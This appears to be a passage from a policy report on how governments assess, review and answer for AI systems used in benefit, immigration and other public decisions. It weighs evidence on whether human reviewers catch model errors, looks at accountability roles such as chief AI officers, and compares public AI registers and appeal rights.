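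His most useful observation is that reviewers stop expecting errors in routine, high-stakes tasks because AI does these well and they see correct outputs day after day. Adding a reviewer to a high-stakes tier may therefore provide less protection than it appears to, especially if the work is monotonous.

The matrix is also cruder than a questionnaire in other ways. It has only two settings for each property, and almost everything a disability agency does could affect someone's rights. It also doesn't account for what happens after an error. Summarising a veteran's medical file is a varied task with high stakes, so the matrix would rule out Canada's Claim Summary Tool. Yet a bad summary is much less dangerous because officials must read the whole file before refusing a claim. The premise that AI performs badly on varied work is weaker for today's language models than for the scoring systems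 agencies bought ten years ago. An agency should test that premise on its own files before assuming it is true or false.

Assigning a task to a category also takes judgement, and an agency could be as optimistic about that as about a score. But an outsider could easily challenge a claim that judging a fluctuating illness is routine. A doubtful judgement could more easily go unnoticed in a questionnaire with 65 weighted answers.

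### When the risk changes after launch

A grade describes the system and its surroundings when someone completed the form. Canada requires departments to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's scope guide gives examples of changes that call for a new assessment, such as serving a different group of clients or upgrading the system's analytical capabilities. Security patches do not require one, nor does retraining a model if it doesn't significantly affect how the system works.

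This covers changes to the software better than changes around it. The disability agency could lose a third of its caseworkers, cutting the time for each refusal from 40 minutes to 25, or a new illness could spread whose symptoms doctors rarely record in a form the model can use. In both cases, refusals would be more likely to be wrong, even though the code and the formal scope had not changed. Only the scheduled review would pick this up, and departments choose how often to hold it. The guidance suggests more frequent reviews for systems at levels III and IV and those that affect many people.

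Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes sunset clauses, under which permission to use a high-risk system would expire after a set period. To keep using the system, the agency would have to show that it still works and get fresh approval. Under Canada's rules, by contrast, a system keeps running when its review is overdue. Mackenzie-Gray Scott would also limit each system to the uses that an authority had approved, so an agency wanting to reuse the disability model for housing claims would need a new assessment.

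Expiry dates are risky in a benefit system because a late renewal could interrupt people's payments. Unless the agency had kept staff who could take over, the approving body would be under pressure to renew almost anything. A fixed date also does little about a problem that starts soon after approval. The agency could set triggers for an earlier assessment, such as a rise in successful appeals or a fall in the time caseworkers spend on each refusal. It would need to record both figures from the first day.

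## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Governments usually respond to a high-stakes use of AI by requiring a person to review its output. The case for making that review mandatory rests on four premises:

1. Reviewers can tell when an output is wrong.
2. They act on what they notice.
3. Their changes make decisions better overall.
4. Their presence makes the state more answerable.

Human review helps claimants as a group only if caseworkers act on the errors they notice and fix more decisions than they spoil. Even without that benefit, review could preserve answerability, because a reviewer who corrects nothing might still give the public someone to question.

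Policymakers have mostly assumed that people can oversee algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. None required agencies to test before launch whether people could oversee the system. Green, then at the University of Michigan, concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do so reliably. The EU's data protection supervisor makes a milder criticism, calling many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions overly optimistic (EDPS, 2025).

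### Noticing a wrong output

Automation bias causes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow bad advice although other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first documented both among pilots and others who monitor machines, and Green cites similar behaviour in police work. Officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

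The best evidence that reviewers can do better comes from a software fault at the child abuse and neglect hotline run by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 a model has given them a score from 1 to 20, which predicts whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. A glitch fed the model some wrong inputs, so workers saw some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) works out the scores the model should have shown and compares them with what the workers did. Its data cover 27,575 records, one for each child in a report, from before and after the model's launch.

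The workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores on their screens. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because among the cases investigated in this range, the county offered services after a home visit in more than half of those with underestimated scores and in only 15% of the others.

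Workers resisted inflated scores less successfully. The software flagged the riskiest reports for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Some of that 57% may have deserved investigation because of what the caller said. Still, a gap of nine percentage points is modest for reports that should not have been flagged.

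De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did as well as they did because they could open the county's records, where the miscalculated information was still correct, and because they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Having a second source made the glitch unusually easy to catch. A caseworker can't catch an error this way when a disability claimant's medical record is thin, because the file has the same gap that misled the model.

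In the experiments that Green reviews, explanations of how a model reached its output, a popular remedy, did not help people use predictions better and sometimes increased their trust in wrong recommendations. Showing people a model's inner workings made them worse at detecting its mistakes. Experience may not help much either. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after repeated use and an explanation of the algorithm.

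For some decisions, nobody can say with confidence what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, where it is unclear whether a reviewer must accept the developer's idea of fairness or may apply another. When the right answer is unsettled, an auditor cannot easily tell whether the reviewer deferred to the system or independently agreed with it. Forecasts are also hard to check, because no document shows whether a child will come to harm next year.

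### Acting on a doubt

Staff at Poland's unemployment service rarely overrode a profiling system that many of them disliked. From 2014 its job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using 24 pieces of information and a scoring system. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and those in the lowest group, about 30% of the total, got little help in practice. Clerks had the final say, but according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they changed just under 1 in 100 profiles.

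Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Trust in the tool does not explain their behaviour well, since 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% of them wanted the system changed. The unemployed could not challenge a profile or demand human intervention, so the clerk was the only check built into the process. The government decided to scrap the system after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than ministers, should have defined the data it used.

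A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected, though it does not by itself prove that they failed. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 1% of all profiles corrected at most a fifth of the errors. Clerks could also have influenced a profile without overriding it, which the rate would miss. They matched people's spoken answers to fixed options, including 22 for the question about the main obstacle to finding work, so a clerk who knew the scoring rules could have steered the result. AlgorithmWatch found that practice varied by local office. In many areas the computer's profile effectively determined the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

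*How context matters* (2025), a study of the same Polish system, argues that researchers have concentrated on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their working conditions. It groups the influences on front-line oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This is a useful correction to the psychological experiments, in which participants usually have time to think and don't have to fear a supervisor.

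The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when a correction took even a little extra work, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Agencies that require written reasons only for overrides likewise make it more work to override the AI than to accept its output.

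Making reviewers accountable can help or hurt, depending on what they have to account for. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. In Poland, however, clerks expected to be held accountable for changing a profile much more than for accepting one.

### Which outputs reviewers change

Reviewers who don't follow an AI's recommendation may bring their own preferences to the decision. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, examined this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then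 trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and the "fair" models left both out.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group worked alone, another saw recommendations from a fair model, and a third saw recommendations from a generic model. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and that the fair one minimised the effect of gender and nationality. Participants followed recommendations from the two models equally often.

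Without a model's advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The generic models favoured men and Germans, and participants who used them discriminated against women and Italians. The fair models removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A group of reviewers can evidently reject much of what a model recommends and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices.

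The participants were not officials, and only a few euros were at stake. In follow-up interviews, though, they said they put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness, which many caseworkers would recognise. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and resisting it when it doesn't, in Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a machine or a person. When the researchers repeated the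 design with civil servants, they did not find this pattern. They suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence is still weaker among officials than among the public.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose benefit claims for checking, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials examined the high-scoring claims by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic machines* found that these officials received no information about why the model had picked a claim. A high score therefore gave them grounds for suspicion but no reasons they could test. The authority stopped payments and demanded large repayments from thousands of families, often over minor mistakes, and the government resigned in January 2021. The model does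 not explain all of this, since officials also applied harsh repayment rules.

Frequent overrides can also be a problem. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. Judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' use of the tool had significantly widened or narrowed racial gaps. The difference suggests that the number of overrides does not show how good they are.

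### Counting the errors that remain

Review improves decisions overall only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. In a hypothetical example, a system decides 100,000 cases and gets 2,000 wrong. Reviewers check every case and correct half of the errors, which leaves 1,000. They also wrongly change 1% of the 98,000 correct outputs, which adds 980. The total is then 1,980 errors, 20 fewer than before. At three minutes a case, the review takes 5,000 staff hours, or 250 hours for each error avoided.

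In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only when *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). Reviewers of equal skill therefore help less as the machine improves, and eventually do harm:

| Machine errors in 100,000 cases | Errors reviewers miss (half) | Correct outputs they spoil (1%) | Errors after review |
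|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 900 | 5,900 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 |
| 500 | 250 | 995 | 1,245 |

In the last row, the agency would have made fewer than half as many mistakes if it had left the system's outputs unchanged. Reviewers who know a system is good may become more cautious about changing its outputs, which would lower *f* but probably *c* as well.

The total number of errors doesn't show who bears them. Suppose that half of the 2,000 mistakes are wrongful refusals, and that all 980 correct decisions spoiled by reviewers are refusals they turned into grants. Review then halves the number of people wrongly refused, from 1,000 to 500, while wrongful grants rise from 1,000 to 1,480. For a disability benefit, many governments would accept that trade-off, though their finance ministries might not. If reviewers instead turn correct grants into refusals, as the American judges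 in effect did when they detained people the tool would have released, the total is the same but the result is much worse. An agency should therefore count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately.

Mandatory review is justified only if the tool does better with human reviewers than without them, and studies often don't test this. In Allegheny County, the share of investigated reports that led to no services fell from 63% to 56% after the tool was introduced, so the workers' choices apparently improved with its help. But that result doesn't show whether the workers improved on the tool's own recommendations. The European experiment allows a version of that comparison. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, and those who had a model's advice earned no more than those who had none.

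In that experiment, the best-paying strategy included following the model that discriminated, because decisions were judged by how well they predicted sums completed or money repaid. On that measure, a reviewer who refused to penalise women would have appeared to be changing correct outputs to wrong ones. An agency can therefore use the formula only after it has decided what counts as a correct decision.

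### Who gets the blame

When something goes wrong, a human reviewer is easy to blame but may have had little control over what happened. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

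Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But he objects that the chief and the vendors chose to put a tool with that record into use, and that discussing the detective's conduct drew attention away from their choice. He sees the same pattern in Austria, where the employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations.

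Courts have relied on human discretion in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, their discretion does not remove the court's worries about its accuracy.

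This is a good argument against treating the reviewer as the only person responsible. It is a weaker argument against the idea that a reviewer can add to accountability, since an agency could publish its leaders' reasons for adopting a tool and also require a named official to sign each decision. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues note in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* that researchers lack crucial knowledge about how citizens assign responsibility when public bodies use AI.

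### When the output is a draft

The officials and professionals in these studies reviewed scores, matches, profiles or recommendations. Officials now increasingly review summaries and draft letters written by language models, and there is little direct evidence of how well they catch the errors in these texts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Some of the older findings may therefore apply to this newer work better than others.

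People may be better at catching factual errors than the pessimistic view of human judgement suggests. Much of the older research asked people to second-guess a forecast, a task at which statistical models tend to do better. Checking a summary against a medical file is different because the file contains the answer. The Parliament Magazine notes that millions of users have easily spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's replies. However, those users could report only the errors they noticed, so their experience doesn't show what share of errors people catch.

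The encouraging result from Allegheny County may not carry over either. Its workers saw only a score, so they had good reason to look elsewhere for the facts. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that workers who also saw the information behind the score might have trusted it and stopped examining the original data. A fluent two-page summary creates the same risk. Newly hired caseworkers may also never have learned to assess a claim unaided, whereas the Allegheny staff had done so for years.

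Override rates are also harder to interpret when a caseworker edits a draft than when a Polish clerk either accepted a profile or changed it. The caseworker can keep the draft's refusal but rewrite every reason, or correct one diagnosis and leave the rest. A system that logs only the final outcome will record both as agreement.

The finding about effort is the most likely to hold, because reading an original file takes far longer than reading its summary, however well the summary is written.

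### Testing the reviewer before launch

Green proposes to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and get approval from the public or an elected body. He does not want agencies to let algorithms run without people, nor does he want a general ban on algorithms.

The agency would first ask whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would prohibit some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

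| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide by default; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide by default; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people were to work with the algorithm, the agency would then test them together. Green suggests starting with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal basic problems, and then testing practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the tests suggested that it improved people's decisions and that they could oversee it as expected. It would keep monitoring afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities, because judges' use of such tools has changed over time.

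The disability agency could run such a test with 600 old claims that a panel of senior caseworkers has decided afresh. Some caseworkers would decide the claims without the model, others would review the model's drafts, and the agency would also record the model's own recommendations. The test should include enough claims with thin medical records to measure errors in that group. The results would give the agency measured values for *c* and *f* instead of guesses. They would also show whether a different design works better, such as asking caseworkers for a provisional view before they see the draft, which Green lists among the more promising ideas.

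Laboratory tests can overstate how many errors caseworkers catch, because caseworkers will read more carefully when they know researchers are watching than they do at the end of a busy week. An agency could reduce this problem by adding claims with known errors to ordinary work after the system launches, with safeguards to stop any wrong decision from taking effect. Staff may resent this as a trap, so managers would need to agree the method with them and use the results to judge the system rather than individuals.

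Public approval is the more difficult half of the proposal. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and win the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. That suits a city with a handful of such tools, but a national government with hundreds of high-stakes systems could easily turn approval into a formality. Delay also does harm when the existing process is slow or unfair. The test is much easier to defend, since it is hard to see why an agency should promise the public a safeguard it has never tried.

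*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that deals with human and machine bias together. The system would give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which professionals in the paper's experiment said they lacked.

Green warns that better testing will not settle the matter. Even if reviewers corrected every mistake, an unjust system would remain unjust, and their success would make it harder for critics to argue that the agency should not use it at all.

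### Dignity, discretion and lawful authority

Individual review can be defended even if it does not reduce errors, on the grounds that a person with a lot at stake deserves to have another person consider her case. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Counting errors does not address this concern, because a claimant may object to how the agency treated her even if its decision was right. But this defence applies only if the reviewer actually considers the case. A caseworker who signs a refusal after 40 seconds has not done so, and the agency also misleads the claimant if it tells her that a person reviewed her case.

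Another reply is that officials need discretion, since rules cannot cover every circumstance and front-line officials have always adjusted them. Green takes this seriously and cites the philosopher Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. The two positions are compatible because many decisions do not need the kind of judgement Binns describes.

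The need for discretion is a better argument for having people make decisions than for having them review a machine's. Green reports experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to everything else, often without noticing. A caseworker who reads a low score first may sincerely believe she is considering the whole person. If the agency involves her for her discretion, it should let her use it before she sees the score, and for some decisions it should not use a score at all.

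The strongest argument for keeping a human decision-maker is legal, and it does not depend on any experiment. If a statute gives a decision to an official, a machine does not gain the power to make it by being more accurate. An agency with excellent test results would still have to ask parliament to change the law. Germany's limits on fully automated administrative acts and Australia's guidance for officials preparing legislation both follow this reasoning.

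Green's test and these replies therefore conflict less than they appear to. He asks for evidence that reviewers do what the agency says they do, and an agency that justifies review by dignity or discretion can supply different evidence, such as how long caseworkers spend on each file, whether they speak to the claimant, and how often they depart from the draft for reasons the model could not consider. If the only justification is that the statute requires an official's signature, the agency should say so and not also tell claimants that the signature protects them from the machine's mistakes.

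## Who answers for a government AI system, and what the public can see

A caseworker who signs a refusal oversees the AI model that drafted it, but she did not choose the model, negotiate its contract or decide how many files she must close in a day. Someone has to answer for those choices too. In the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, accountability means explaining and justifying one's conduct to another party who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Oversight can still change the outcome of a case, whereas accountability mostly comes afterwards and may fall on someone who never saw the file.

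The official who answers for the system needs broader powers than a reviewer, such as hiring more staff, demanding tests from the supplier or switching the system off, because without them the official can only explain what other people decided.

### Ministers, officials and software

In British central government, the law holds the minister responsible for a decision, rather than the official who reviews it. The Carltona principle, established by a 1943 court case, treats a civil servant's decision as the minister's own, not as that of a separate person. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, explained the principle in her November lecture, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026), and called it the core principle on which the civil service still operates.

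If the disability agency were part of a British ministry, a caseworker's refusal would therefore be the minister's decision in law. Parliament could question the minister about it, even if she had never heard of the claimant. This gives the public a clear person to hold to account, but she answers for millions of decisions and cannot know why a model gave one claimant a low score. The AI Playbook asks departments to appoint a senior responsible owner, who is much better placed to find out.

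The Carltona principle also concerns decisions made by people. An official can exercise judgement on a minister's behalf, but it is far less clear that software can. A department should therefore not assume that the principle covers a refusal no official has considered.

### Accountable officials and chief AI officers

Each Australian agency must appoint an accountable official, who oversees how the agency carries out the national AI policy. A separate 2025 plan for the public service added chief AI officers, whose job is mainly to spread the use of AI. In its public statement, reproduced in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*, the Department of Home Affairs says its accountable official monitors AI policies and oversees assurance, while its chief AI officer "advocates for strategic change" and oversees experimentation. The department's chief data officer does both jobs.

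Other agencies divide the work between two people. At the Department of Social Services, the chief information officer is the accountable official and an executive at deputy secretary level is the chief AI officer, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The Department of Education also appointed two people. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* records that in May 2026 the department made its chief AI officer responsible for leading adoption and sponsoring high-value uses. In October the department removed the description of both officers' duties, including the accountable official's responsibility for overseeing risk assessments. It may well still divide the work the same way, but outsiders can no longer tell.

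In the United States, the chief AI officer holds both roles by design. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), that officer also reviews each use of AI to decide whether it is high-impact, according to DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial website about the department's inventory.

*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a revised DHS directive, in force since September 2026, expands the chief AI officer's power to waive safeguards. The officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on particular uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers never have to expire, and that the officer can grant them without telling Congress or the public and without an independent check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. The directive requires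 waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, and agencies must report waivers of the federal minimum practices to OMB. But Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects any competent chief AI officer to be able to explain away a conflict with other policies. The revision also narrowed the chief privacy officer's duty from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it complies with them.

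Combining the roles has advantages. An officer who works with project teams from the start hears about problems early, and managers may listen more to someone who also brings them useful tools. A small agency may have nobody else who understands the technology. But an officer whose superiors judge her by adoption has a reason to grant exemptions. Agencies could keep one officer in both roles and have a second official, with no adoption target, decide on waivers and on lowering a system's risk tier. At DHS, the privacy and civil rights offices are the obvious candidates.

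### The moral crumple zone

Appointing a senior official does not stop blame from falling on the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Automation moves much of the control from operators to designers and managers, but people still tend to blame whoever acted last.

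Elish draws on accidents in older automated systems. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, leaving the aircraft to pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude. The operators and pilots made real mistakes, but Elish criticises public accounts for dwelling on them and paying less attention to the designs that had made them likely.

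A caseworker with 40 seconds per file is in a similar position. If journalists later discover 10,000 wrongful refusals, caseworkers will have signed all of them, not the manager who set the pace.

Blame can also move between organisations. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability for their systems to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. In the disability agency, that principle would make managers answer for workloads and caseworkers for how they use the time they have.

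Supporters of named responsibility reply that people take more care when they will have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages careful thinking mainly when people know in advance that they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know, and who cares how they reached their decision. A caseworker whose manager plainly wants files closed knows what her audience wants to hear, so making her more accountable to that manager will probably make her better at defending agreement with the model.

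The reply is more convincing for senior officials. An official who must report a model's error rate to a parliamentary committee every year has a reason to measure it, and perhaps the budget to reduce it. To judge her conduct fairly, the committee would also need a record of her decisions, including how long caseworkers get for each file. A caseworker who has 40 minutes for a file and signs without opening it is still at fault, because she could have read it.

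### What governments publish

Outsiders can question officials about a system only if they know that it exists and what staff do with its output. Governments publish very different amounts of this information:

| Public record | What each entry covers | What readers learn about human review |
|---|---|---|
| US inventories | One AI use | Details of safeguards for high-impact uses, often incomplete |
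| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | One algorithmic tool | How staff use the output, their training and the route of appeal |
| Dutch algorithm register | One algorithm, including some that are not AI | A description of human intervention |
| Canadian AI register | One AI system | Little, though published impact assessments give more |
| Australian transparency statements | A whole agency | General commitments |

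The British template is the most useful of these for someone who wants to understand a decision, because departments are asked to explain where a tool fits into the work around it. But it mainly covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. The Dutch register, launched in December 2022, is broader and includes entries from municipalities, which often run the services people depend on most. *Bureaucratic Silences*, the study of Canada's register, criticises the register for describing the technology while leaving out much of the discretion and training that staff need to use the technology.

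US inventory entries vary a great deal. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* has columns for each use's name, description, status and techniques, so a reader can find out which model staff use for drafting but not who checks the drafts.

### Homeland Security's inventory

DHS has published more than many agencies. Its inventory of AI uses grew from 67 in 2023 to 158 active ones in the next version, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. The quality of the entries was uneven from the start. In 2024 GAO found that the department did not verify whether they were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed was not AI.

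In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's latest AI inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that GAO checked whether the information was present, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could use it to assess a system's risks.

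The entry for Mobile Fortify, the app that immigration agents use to identify people biometrically, supports their criticism. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave no results or error rate. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers act on the app's matches, also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. ICE therefore depends on Customs and Border Protection to know how often matches are wrong. EconoTimes also notes that an earlier inspector general's audit found 66 uses that the department had left out of its public reporting without formal justification.

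The Department of Homeland Security revised its inventory in the summer, months after the April compliance deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with January's. Customs and Border Protection no longer classed an identity tool for travellers as high-impact, without giving a reason, and had deleted the risk information it previously supplied. ICE had moved a licence plate tool back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard entries, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. A translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

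Some of the revisions were improvements. The translation entry now names the vendor and describes risks and how staff reduce them. The department also explained one of its downgrades, for a visa database, by describing the tool as an advanced search function. But readers learned what the department had removed only because a journalist compared two versions. OMB could require agencies to keep old versions online and give a reason whenever they remove a safeguard entry.

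Critics can test an agency's reasons for classifying an AI system only if the agency publishes them, so even unconvincing reasons are useful. DHS says its border surveillance towers are not high-impact because "the AI merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Froude is persuasive about deployment, but an arrest is harder to attribute to the tower, since agents can see and question the person when they arrive.

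### Promises added and dropped in Australia

An independent website, the APS AI Tracker, stores successive versions of Australian agencies' transparency statements. A language model writes the site's notes on the changes, and these are sometimes inconsistent. For example, according to the notes, the Department of Education removed the same ban on combining AI with existing automated decision programmes twice, in April and October 2026. The agencies' own wording is a better guide to what they promised.

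The education department's wording changed most. Until April, the department ruled out fully automated AI outputs. It then stated that it "does not use AI for automated decision-making", and in October changed this to "does not use AI to make final decisions". Because of the word "final", a model could draft every refusal without breaking the new promise, as long as an official signed each one. But the October statement also discloses that AI supports decisions and recruitment administration, and it requires a suitably skilled member of staff to review outputs before relying on them. The department now promises less about AI's role and more about what staff will do, which is probably a more accurate account of how it works.

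The Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, similarly added one commitment and dropped another. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* shows that in June the authority promised that AI would not make final enforcement decisions without "accountable human judgment". It dropped a commitment not to plan AI for services that the public might use directly or that might significantly affect them. The replacement states only that the authority "does not currently deploy AI in direct interactions with the public", which covers neither future plans nor indirect effects. The authority also stopped stating which position its accountable official holds.

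Home Affairs added a promise that no AI system makes administrative decisions, or takes actions affecting individuals, without human review. The Department of Social Services went further and promised that a person checks every AI output before anyone acts on it. That is hard to verify in a department whose staff use several AI assistants. A narrower commitment, added in September, is more useful because an auditor could check whether staff follow it. The National Redress Scheme, which compensates survivors of institutional child sexual abuse, now uses AI to convert scanned and handwritten applications into machine-readable text. Authorised staff must compare the text with the original before making any decision, and the original remains the authoritative version.

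### Notice, reasons and a second decision

The disability claimant with the thin medical record might learn from a register that the agency uses a scoring model, but she needs individual notice to learn that the model scored her. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps between regulators leave some without redress. The US minimum practices include appeals but no general duty to tell people that AI contributed to a decision, so someone may have a right to challenge the AI's role but no reason to suspect that AI was involved. The claimant should receive notice with the refusal at the latest, while she still has time to appeal.

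She also needs reasons she can act on. Telling her that the model rated her claim weak gives her nothing to answer. If the agency writes that it found no specialist's report from the past two years, she can send one or explain that she has been on a waiting list.

An official with the power to change the result must then reconsider the claim. Australia's aged care assessors lacked that power. The official should read the original file before seeing the score or the first refusal, and preferably should not be the caseworker who signed that refusal. Otherwise the appeal may only repeat the first review.

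Agencies do not always accept that an appeal is necessary. In its summer update, DHS raised an airport screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact but marked an appeal process as not applicable. Bowman told FedScoop that the tool could contribute to someone being refused travel or detained. The high-impact classification means that the tool's output is a principal basis for a significant decision or action. That conflicts with the reasoning DHS may have used, that the tool only informs an officer.

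The accountable official should also receive the results of successful appeals. Tribunals corrected individual Robodebt debts for years while the government kept using the method that produced them. If half of the successful appeals at the disability agency involved thin medical records, the official would have good evidence that the model needed changing and could not easily claim later that she hadn't known.

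### Keeping the records

An appeal can establish what went wrong only if the agency has kept the evidence. In the United States, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how agencies should decide which AI materials count as federal records. The memo, dated 21 August, covers inputs, outputs, data, audit trails and software. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) quotes the memo as saying that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself," create a record. Whether material counts as a record depends on how staff create, maintain and use it, and prompts and outputs may qualify if they influence an agency's wider operations. FedScoop reported that staff who use AI only for "personal convenience" need not keep the results under the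 retention rules.

Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarise a medical file, and the summary leaves out a consultant's letter. If she refuses the claim because of that omission, the summary is the best evidence of how the mistake happened. It seems sensible to treat the summary as a record from the moment she uses it to make the decision. This is difficult in practice because she has to recognise that it is a record before anyone knows there was a mistake, when she might think of it as rough notes.

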